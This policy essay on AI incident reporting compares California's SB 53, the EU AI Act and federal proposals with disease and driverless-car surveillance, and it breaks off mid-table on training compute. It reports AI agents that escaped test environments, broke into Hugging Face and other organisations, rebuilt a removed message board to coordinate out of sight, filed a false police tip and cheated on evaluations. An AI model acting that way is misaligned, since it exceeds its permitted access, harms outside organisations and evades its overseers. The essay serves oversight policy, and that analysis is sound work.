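In the view of California officials, OpenAI had nothing to report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. METR published its findings about the logs more than two weeks later. Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website. It also reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had nevertheless announced an investigation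 into the Hugging Face attack.

### Reporting before the facts are known

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law requires a developer to know whether an incident demonstrates increased catastrophic risk before reporting it. To judge that, an official would want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. Usually only an investigation can answer these questions, and without a report the authority may never start one. They write that "the purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information."

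The patient at UC Davis was in a similar position. The patient needed a known link to the outbreak to qualify for a test, but testing people without such a link was the way to discover that they were catching the virus.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, so they can investigate before deciding whether it must be reported. But they make that decision in private, and they have to interpret contested terms such as "deceptive". If a developer concludes that it has nothing to report, the state receives no record of the decision and can't check it.

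The International Health Regulations handle early uncertainty better because officials can call an illness unexpected before they know its cause. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach for AI, basing the duty to report on whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. The events they suggest are those that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. Loss of control or deception would still require a report, but a developer would no longer have to establish either one for an event to be reportable.

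### Whether the European definition covers tests

In Europe, much of the disagreement is about when the AI Act starts to apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty because OpenAI was running an internal test of an unreleased model. He calls the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding capability evaluations before release. He points out that aviation authorities investigate accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones.

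Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees. He told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed his comments and the opposing view of an unnamed Commission official. The official accepted that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

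Whether OpenAI had to report the attack also depends on which model carried it out. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never put on the market, and The Next Web noted that the Act's duties apply only to models on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, counters in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe and that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. If both models took part, a regulator might need to know how much each contributed, and the evidence for that is in OpenAI's logs. Bastians and Herbosch, who think OpenAI did have to report the attack, warn that future incidents may not be reportable. An escape involving only unreleased models would presumably be harder to bring under the Act.

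OpenAI's later behaviour suggests that the threshold for seriousness is unclear too. The company filed an incident report about the German website, a dormant wiki that its agents had used to send each other messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, couldn't find a part of the definition that obviously applied. Nobody had died, critical infrastructure kept running, and the harm to property was hardly serious. The company filed no formal report for another security incident, known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv observed that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The reports the AI Office receives may therefore depend as much on how cautious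 a company's lawyers are as on what its agents do.

### Near misses and events inside the company

Most reform proposals would drop the requirement that someone has already been harmed. Some would do this by including near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of "incident" that covers events that caused real-world harm and events that could have but didn't. As of July 2025, there was no consensus on what "incident" should mean for AI.

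In the months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to the company's own technical report, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Küsters, drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, adds that the company found and removed the agents' message board. A model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the activity that followed ended in the break-in. If the law had covered near misses, the first message board would probably have triggered a duty to report before the agents reached Hugging Face. A report might not have helped, though, because with 15 days to file, the company could have submitted it after the attack was over.

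GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of events that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and voluntary disclosures by developers. Arnold and Llerena also want reporting rules to cover models that the public can't use yet. Developers tend to run their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

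Hennis notes that the AI Act doesn't mention near misses, but that the EU's code of practice requires companies to consider them when identifying risks and to reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that a risk has become unacceptable. Companies therefore have to keep track of near misses, but a near miss alone doesn't trigger a report.

The Hugging Face attack would clearly count as a "control incident" as NIST, the NSA and CISA defined the term in October 2026. The agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed them to take, and those actions compromised the limits OpenAI had set. The attack would count even though OpenAI was running a test, and it would have counted even if the agents had never left the company's own network. A developer can also apply most of the definition on the first day, because the developer doesn't need to estimate catastrophic risk or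 decide whether a model was being deceptive.

The federal definition excludes behaviour that an outsider caused, which repeats the problem Arnold and Llerena describe. In the first hours, an agent hijacked by an attacker may look exactly like one that has gone wrong by itself, and telling them apart takes an investigation. A safer rule would require developers to report both and determine the cause later.

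Congress has also considered wider definitions. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, defines catastrophic risk much as California does (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). But three of its four triggers for a report require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. One of the three is loss of control of a model, with no minimum for injuries or dollar losses. The commentator, who is not a lawyer, takes this to mean a developer would have 72 hours to report any model that breaks out of its test environment.

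An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also didn't require actual harm for an event to be reportable, but it didn't cover deception, according to the comparison with state laws in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. OpenAI would have had a strong case for not reporting the Hugging Face attack under California's law, but almost none under the FRONTIER Act.

### The case for a narrow mandate

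The most obvious problem with a broad definition is that it could generate too many reports. Months before the Hugging Face attack, METR reported that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". If every such attempt counted as a near miss, a developer could have thousands to report from a single round of testing. There are far fewer frontier developers than clinics and laboratories, but each runs agents on an enormous scale. Küsters argues that when companies monitor their own agents, a warning sign that turns up across millions of runs is useless as an alarm. A state agency with a small staff would have the same trouble with the reports and might overlook an important one.

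A broad definition can also make the data worse. Developers who must decide what "could have" caused harm will reach different answers, and the most conscientious one may look the most dangerous because it reports the most. Arguments about scope can also last for years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented that the term "critical safety incident" reminded it of the 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

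A Cal OES spokesperson defended California's threshold by telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. It is reasonable to exclude some incidents. A stolen laptop or a leaked customer database may have nothing to do with the behaviour of a frontier model, and other laws probably cover it. The Hugging Face attack was different because the models themselves carried it out. A legislature could exclude ordinary security breaches and still require a report when a developer's agents break into another company.

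A narrow definition can still be unclear. SB 53's deception category covers very few events, but people who have studied it disagree about whether the year's best-known AI incident was one of them. The objection to vague terms applies at least as much to the current law as to its proposed replacements.

A threshold that almost nothing reaches also makes compliance hard to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If Cal OES expects no reports and gets none, it can't tell whether developers had no serious incidents or didn't report them. Arnold and Llerena add that when the only reportable events involve mass casualties or enormous damage, the government will already know about them from the news.

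The argument about overload is strongest when each report is long and needs an urgent response. California requires four items per report, including the date. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law requiring so little per report can cover many more events, and that legislators could keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They also expect that some kinds of event will no longer be worth reporting once they are well understood. This answers part of the worry about volume, at least for developers, but the agency would still need enough staff to read the reports.

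### Suspected, probable and confirmed incidents

Disease surveillance avoids some of these problems by grading cases rather than sorting every event into "case" or "not a case". The WHO's March 2020 guidance divided COVID-19 cases into three classes according to the strength of the evidence. No AI law uses such a scheme, but adapting it would be fairly easy.

| Class | COVID-19, WHO guidance of March 2020 | Possible equivalent for AI |
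|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Respiratory illness plus recent time in an affected area or contact with a case; or severe illness with no other explanation | An agent has acted outside its limits, and the developer doesn't yet know why or what it affected |
| Probable | A suspected case with an inconclusive test or no access to one | Logs indicate that the agent evaded controls or reached an outside system, but the cause or extent is uncertain |
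| Confirmed | A positive laboratory test, with or without symptoms | An investigation has established the facts, and they meet the legal definition |

Under a scheme like this, OpenAI could have filed a few lines about a suspected incident when it found the agents' message board. It would have upgraded the report when it connected its agents to the break-in, and again after the investigations. Nobody would have had to define deception in the first week. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a modest version of this in the Commission's template for the largest models, which lets a company limit its first report to what it knows so far.

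These classes measure certainty, and legislators would have to treat severity separately. A developer may fully understand a near miss and know that it did no harm, while a suspected incident could turn out to be nothing or a disaster. A law might therefore require a short notice of any suspected escape, however minor it seems, and a full report only for confirmed incidents and the worst near misses.

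Publishing the classes separately also keeps the statistics comparable over time when a definition changes. On 14 April 2020, New York City added to its COVID-19 death toll 3,778 people who had probably died of the disease but had never tested positive, raising the total above 10,000. Because the city showed confirmed and probable deaths in separate columns, researchers could keep using the confirmed series.

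The scheme worked for COVID-19 largely because a laboratory test could eventually confirm or rule out most suspected cases. No equivalent test exists for deception or loss of control, so some AI incidents might stay "probable" and never be confirmed. Others might stay "suspected" because the developer had no reason to investigate further. The EU's code of practice offers some protection against this by requiring updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report but doesn't require it to, so a suspected incident could stay that way indefinitely.

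## How events become counts, and counts become rates

A case definition determines which events belong in a count, but the count can still rise or fall for reasons unrelated to danger. If a state agency receives two incident reports about AI agents in one quarter and nine in the next, the agents may have become more dangerous, people may be using them more, or developers may have started checking their logs more closely.

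The number of reports an agency should expect depends on four quantities:

expected reports = exposure × event rate × share detected × share reported

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an event could occur, such as miles driven or tasks agents carry out. The event rate is the number of events per unit of exposure, and it is usually what people want to know when they ask whether a technology is getting safer. Ascertainment is the share of events that are detected multiplied by the share of detected events that are reported.

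Here is an invented example, in which the reportable event is an agent breaking out of its limits:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 30 million |
| Events per million tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Events | 20 | 30 |
| Share detected | 20% | 60% |
| Share of detected events reported | 50% | 50% |
| Reports | 2 | 9 |

The agency receives 4.5 times as many reports, even though each task is half as likely to go wrong. The number of tasks and the share of events detected both tripled (3 × 3 × 0.5 = 4.5).

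Dividing the number of reports by the number of tasks gives 0.2 reports per million tasks in the first quarter and 0.3 in the second. This apparent rate rises by half even though the true rate falls by half. To get the true rate, an analyst must also divide by ascertainment, the share of events that are reported, which is 10% in the first quarter and 30% in the second.

An analyst can measure a trend without knowing the level of ascertainment, as long as that level stays the same. If ascertainment had been 10% in both quarters, the agency would have received three reports in the second quarter. Reports per million tasks would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, halving as the true rate did.

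Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If events are independent, an agency that averages two reports per quarter will receive none in about one quarter out of seven, and four or more about as often. AI incidents may well not be independent, since one flaw in a test environment can affect many runs. That would make a single quiet or busy quarter even less informative.

### Reports that have not arrived yet

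Recent counts also leave out events that have not been reported yet. Suppose 40% of reports normally arrive within a month of the event. If an agency has 12 reports about events from a month ago, it should expect about 30 in total, because 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30. Epidemiologists call this correction nowcasting. Without it, the latest weeks on a chart tend to show a decline even when events are just as frequent as before.

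The correction assumes that people report as slowly as they used to. If a new law has made developers quicker, so that 60% of reports now arrive within a month, the real total is 20 reports and the estimate of 30 is 50% too high. Nowcasting also doesn't account for events that nobody will ever report, so an analyst would still have to divide the estimated number of reports by ascertainment to estimate the number of events.

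### What testing did to COVID-19 counts

Tests for COVID-19 were scarce at first. As supplies grew during 2020, doctors began testing people with milder symptoms, and later people with none.

Suppose a city's hospitals test 1,000 seriously ill people in one week and find 300 infections. The next week they have enough tests for 5,000 people, and they find 300 infections among 1,000 seriously ill people and 200 among 4,000 people with mild coughs. The epidemic looks as if it is growing by case count, which has risen from 300 to 500, but shrinking by the share of tests that come back positive, which has fallen from 30% to 10%. The number of infected people in the city may not have changed. Neither figure gives the share of the whole city that is infected, because the hospitals did not test a random sample of residents.

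AI developers create the same kind of selection when they review only the transcripts that an automated filter flags. If they loosen the filter, they will probably find more incidents but fewer per transcript they read.

Home tests, which became common in many richer countries during 2021 and 2022, caused a different problem. Health departments often didn't learn of a positive result unless the person reported it or also took a laboratory test. The share of infections detected could therefore rise while the share officially counted fell. Something similar happens when a business notices that an AI agent has misbehaved, fixes the damage and never tells the developer.

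The share of infections that are detected can change greatly within a few weeks. Zhang, Vynnycky and colleagues (2021), in *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China*, fitted a model of both viral spread and reporting to China's daily counts of confirmed cases, deaths and recoveries. They estimated that China detected 3.5% of infections before 19 January 2020 (95% interval 1.7% to 8.3%) and 36.6% after that date (26.1% to 55.4%). Even if the number of infections had stayed constant, this change would have multiplied the case count by about ten.

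The researchers used the model to estimate the date of the change within a window of about three weeks. The estimated date makes sense because on 20 January Chinese officials announced that the virus was spreading from person to person, and the government made COVID-19 a notifiable disease. Zhang and colleagues think the early figure was low mainly because doctors knew little about the disease and its definition was unclear. This fits Tsang and colleagues' findings on the effect of China's broader case definitions.

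There is reason for some caution about the exact percentages. Before fitting the model, the researchers set 25% as the maximum for the early figure and the minimum for the later one, so the results could not have shown that detection got worse. The maximum probably made little difference, because the early estimate is far below it, but the later interval starts only just above the minimum. The model also implies that the share of infected people who died rose from 0.33% to 3.51% when detection improved, which is hard to believe of the same virus. This increase comes from assuming that confirmed patients were equally likely to die before and after 19 January, even though doctors had begun to confirm a much larger share of infections.

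### Driverless cars in the news and in official records

AI incident counts can rarely be checked against better ones, but driverless cars in California are an exception. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must report each year how many miles the cars drove autonomously.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the DMV's collision reports to test whether someone could have worked out what was happening on the roads from the AI Incident Database alone. Volunteers compile this public database mostly from news stories, and it held 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

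The two monthly counts mostly did not rise and fall together. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. News takes time to appear, so the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation, at a two-month shift, was only 0.199, and none of the shifts gave a statistically significant result.

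They then sorted each month into one of six phases, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". Public health agencies used phases like this during the pandemic to decide how to respond when exact counts were unreliable. The researchers assigned phases once from the news-based record and once from the collision reports. The two assignments agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. The resulting kappa of 0.062 is barely better than chance and far below what Miller and colleagues found even for COVID-19 deaths.

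Some of this disagreement was inevitable. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, and the method automatically put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The DMV received at least one collision report every month, so those months could never match. But even in the 39 months when the database had an incident, the phases agreed only about 13 times.

The paper gives its comparison period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but it reports results for 85. Either the dates or the number of months must be wrong, so the third decimal place of the 0.123 correlation means little. But only a very large correction would make the correlation strong.

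The two records moved in opposite directions when Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. In the DMV's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The news-based measure of risk rose in the months after the suspension because the story attracted so much coverage. Someone relying on it would have thought the danger was increasing, even though most of the cars responsible had left the road.

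The average delay between an incident and a news report about it was 170 days. A few very late articles probably account for much of that average, since 95% of the delays fell within six months. The researchers used the delays to nowcast the most recent months.

The researchers had mileage figures only for December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. The database has 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the number per million miles fell, which the researchers think suggests that the incidents are due to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. They may well be right, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the real rate had been constant, a trend at least this strong would still have appeared about 27% of the time. The rate is also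 rough because the incidents come from several states and the miles only from California.

Because the statistics had failed, the researchers read the incident reports the way a panel of experts might. They set aside incidents involving Teslas, which had human drivers supervising them, and found that the rest came almost entirely from California. They identified three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo, another robotaxi company, in February 2016; Cruise's arrival on the state's roads, marked by an incident in June 2022; and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. They report that two of the three match the most important shifts in their data.

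This is a sensible way to use poor data, but it wasn't a blind test. The researchers avoided the mileage and collision records while reading, but they had already analysed them, and they did not recruit an independent panel. They also assume that companies seldom make their cars less safe, so that risk depends mainly on miles driven. With that assumption, they can't use the method to discover that the cars are getting less safe. The researchers accept that they identified changes in where and how much the cars drove, rather than in how dangerous each mile was.

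Most kinds of AI incident, including deepfakes, the study's other example, have no mandatory record to compare with. Developers' incident reports under the new laws could eventually provide one for AI agents. But a mandatory record can include only incidents the reporting company knows about.

### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars. The requirement also covers cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and brake but needs a human to supervise it.

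Some cars automatically send data about a crash to their manufacturer, a capability known as telematics. NHTSA says that companies with such cars give it fuller data more quickly. Telematics is the source companies cite most often for their reports. For Level 2 cars, the next most common source is customer complaints. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars don't transmit data may not know about a crash unless the owner contacts it.

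Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes that Ford learned about late. Ford found out about one in San Antonio two weeks afterwards from a social media post, and about one in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports proposes that manufacturers technically able to receive data from their cars should have a duty to find and report incidents. Without that duty, a company can lower its crash count by not looking for crashes.

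Suppose two manufacturers sell equally safe cars, but one learns of 90% of its reportable crashes and the other learns of 30%. The first will file three times as many reports, and a careless reader will conclude that its cars are three times as dangerous. The same would happen to two AI developers if one monitored all its agents' activity and the other checked a small sample.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't see what happens on other people's computers, just as a manufacturer without telematics can't see what happens in the vehicles it has sold. For this reason, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting duties should extend along the whole supply chain, to the companies that deploy models as well as those that train them.

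NHTSA's counts have two other weaknesses that an AI regulator could easily reproduce. First, the agency can't turn them into rates, because manufacturers don't tell it how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars have driven, though they know both. Second, NHTSA can no longer tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or failed to report them, a problem Cal OES also has. Companies used to file a report every month even if they had no crashes, but NHTSA has dropped that requirement, according to a 2026 notice in the Federal Register.

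### Estimating exposure when nobody reports it

When companies don't report exposure, researchers have to estimate it from whatever is public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method. An analyst first writes a question that states who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has grown. If harm has grown more slowly than exposure, the technology is causing less harm per use, even if total harm is rising.

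Researchers applied the method to NHTSA's crash reports for driverless cars. The number of reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but they estimate that miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million. By that estimate, the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The researchers estimated the 2025 mileage from Waymo's public announcements and the average of two conflicting estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The reporting rules also changed on 16 June 2025, when a revised federal order took effect, according to a public comment on omb.report (2026). The order added a minimum amount of property damage for reporting less severe crashes, and it mostly stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Both changes would tend to reduce the number of reports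 in the second half of 2025, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the new rules.

A second example from the same paper is how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when people talk to them about it. The researchers estimate that such failures in the United States rose from 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. They estimate that all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with failures fell from 60% to about a third. These estimates depend heavily on figures that OpenAI chose to publish about its own users, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbots. They rate their confidence as medium, and in their model the probability that harm per conversation really fell while use grew is only 59%.

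The chatbot example also shows why an incident count needs a clear unit. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When the researchers instead counted the individual harms those entries described, the total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarised patterns across many users. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

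AI agents also make incidents hard to count. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which a database could reasonably record as one incident or 700. Either can work, but a regulator has to count the same way every time and measure exposure in a matching unit.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers because a constant bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. Likewise, constant ascertainment would have left the trend intact in the invented example. But ascertainment of AI incidents was far from constant in the summer of 2026.

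### Why disclosures clustered after July 2026

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search. The company reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems while trying to complete a hacking exercise. The test instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

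Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic and Irregular hadn't noticed either before the search. Without the search, probably no one would have detected any of these events, and no reporting law could have made Anthropic report them.

Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company realised this in August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The total for this kind of incident remained four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

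Anthropic's two searches show how much a rate depends on its denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 21 per million. Four in 481 million is about 0.008 per million, which is more than 2,000 times lower. The rate fell because the wider search deliberately included a great deal of material in which a model was unlikely to have broken into anything, not because Claude became safer. The narrower denominator is closer to real exposure because it includes only runs in which the event could have happened, although it leaves out the runs the first search missed.

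Other companies and outside researchers were finding past incidents too. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) gives dates for most of the incidents below. The entry about probing Hugging Face comes from *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026).

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 accesses outside systems during a test | January | August or later |
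| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during a test | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI's agents hijack Hugging Face accounts and probe the site | May | September |
| Agents of uncertain origin try to hack Canada's national archives | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
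| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 9 October |

These incidents were spread between January and July, before most of the publicity, but a chart by publication date would show a wave that began at the end of July and grew through September. Databases that go by publication date will produce this misleading pattern. For example, the OECD's automated news monitor has an entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September for intrusions that took place between April and July. Hubei's backlog of clinically diagnosed patients distorted China's count in a similar way.

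Some disclosures didn't come from the companies' own searches. Google confirmed its incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them, and the research lab Transluce found the attempts on the Canadian archives. But the Hugging Face attack probably contributed to both disclosures, because it gave journalists and researchers a reason to look.

Several of the incidents also have a common origin. Irregular ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models got out, and it said that Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. An epidemiologist would treat several cases of food poisoning from one restaurant as a single outbreak. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to count the three companies' incidents as independent evidence that agents were becoming harder to control.

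OpenAI tended to disclose incidents in batches. It announced six on 16 September, while introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October it disclosed four more, including two that it rated as critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The new process presumably raised both the share of events that staff detected and the share they reported.

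Many more reports could follow. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had acted in ways an outside evaluator would consider a problem. Most weren't known to have caused harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of incidents produces a large count. In one set of experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic had designed those experiments so that the model couldn't finish the task without escaping, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from the 1.5% figure about how often the model tries to escape in ordinary use.

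Detection also varied with the setting. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that the safeguards on its public products would have detected what the agents were doing. But it had switched some safeguards off for the test, and Anthropic's tests also ran without its usual monitoring. Both companies were therefore watching less closely in the runs where they had asked a model to hack.

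Models improved quickly during 2026, so agents may well still have broken out more often than they did a year earlier. To find out, someone would have to search older records by the same methods and divide the number of incidents in each period by the number of comparable runs. Nowcasting would not help much, because many of these incidents took three or four months to surface as a result of a one-off search rather than a normal reporting delay.

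### The data that a mandate would have to collect

Legislators who want to know whether AI is becoming safer would need developers to report exposure as well as incidents. The simplest way is a regular filing, perhaps every quarter, in which every covered developer states how many tasks its agents carried out, even if it had no incidents. A filing of "40 million tasks, no incidents" is much more informative than no filing, and it would avoid the ambiguity that NHTSA created when it dropped its monthly reports.

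A single total of agent tasks would hide any change in the risky ones, because it would mix hacking tests with millions of tasks that can't lead to a break-in, such as summarising a document offline. Developers would at least have to separate testing, internal use and customer use, and state how many tasks in each gave agents internet access and how many ran with safeguards switched off. Tasks also vary in length from seconds to days, so hours of agent work may be a better measure than the number of tasks.

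To interpret those numbers, the agency would also need to know how well each developer can detect incidents. A developer could report what share of agent activity it monitors and how, how long it keeps its logs, and when it made any major changes to its monitoring. It could also plant artificial incidents in its logs and count how many its monitors catch. If they catch 60 out of 100, the agency has a rough estimate of the share of incidents detected, although real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones.

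Without this information, an absence of reports can be meaningless. Anthropic's contractors generated around 133 million exchanges over about a year while its bioweapon filters neither blocked nor logged anything, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Each incident report would need a few extra items:

- the dates when the event began, when the developer discovered it and when the developer reported it
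- how the developer found it, such as by routine monitoring, by a search of old records or from an outsider
- how many runs and agents were involved
- whether it shares a cause with another incident

Recording the dates of each incident and its report would let an agency plot incidents by when they happened and correct for reporting delays. Recording how the developer found each incident would let the agency separate a backlog from new events, much as Hubei listed its clinically diagnosed cases separately.

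California's four-item report includes the date of the incident but none of the rest. Developers don't have to state when they discovered the incident, although the 15-day deadline runs from that day. Unless Cal OES obtains exposure figures some other way, its first annual report will contain counts that nobody can turn into rates. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice require companies to collect monitoring data after release but don't specify how to analyse it.

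Developers that charge for usage must already count much of it, so the exposure figures should take them little extra work to produce. They may object that the numbers are commercially sensitive. An agency could then keep them confidential and publish only rates for the whole industry. Open-weight models are harder to cover because the developer has no usage figures to give. Cloud companies that host the models could supply some, but nobody could count the tasks that people run on their own machines.

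## Reporting training compute

Legislators use training compute to decide which developers have to report, and on which models. It suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it while planning a training run, before there is a model to test.

Compute was also a fair guide to capability when legislators chose it. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind, reports that more pre-training compute reliably produced a more capable model when the EU was drafting the AI Act. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, then took up 90% to 99% of the total compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute "an imperfect proxy" but add a practical reason for using it. Compute combines the size of a model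 and the amount of training data in one number, so a law needs only one threshold.

### Two ways to estimate it

One method starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, roughly word-sized, that the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and gets 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so an outsider who knows only the total will overestimate the compute.

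The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would do 2.3 × 10^26 operations. At 35% utilisation the total is about 8.2 × 10^25, and at 45% it is 1.05 × 10^26. California's threshold is 10^26, so the law covers the model at 45% but not at 35%. The developer can measure utilisation during the run but has to assume a figure beforehand, and outsiders have to guess.

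The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30% of its estimate. If either figure in the example were correct, the other would be an acceptable estimate. SB 53 doesn't specify a method or a margin of error.

Another difficulty is that the Commission counts operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers equally, although chips can typically do twice as many per second with the less precise 8-bit numbers. If the developer in the example switched to 8-bit numbers and kept utilisation at 35%, its total would double to 1.6 × 10^26 with the same chips and the same 90 days. The model would probably be better, because it could learn from more data in that time, but part of the increase in the total would just reflect less precise operations.

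### What counts towards the total

After pre-training, developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The rewards often come from reward models, which are separate models trained to score those answers. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, and use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher".

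Under the EU guidelines, training compute generally includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions. SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers what to count in one sentence.

| Computation | Included under EU guidelines? | Included under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
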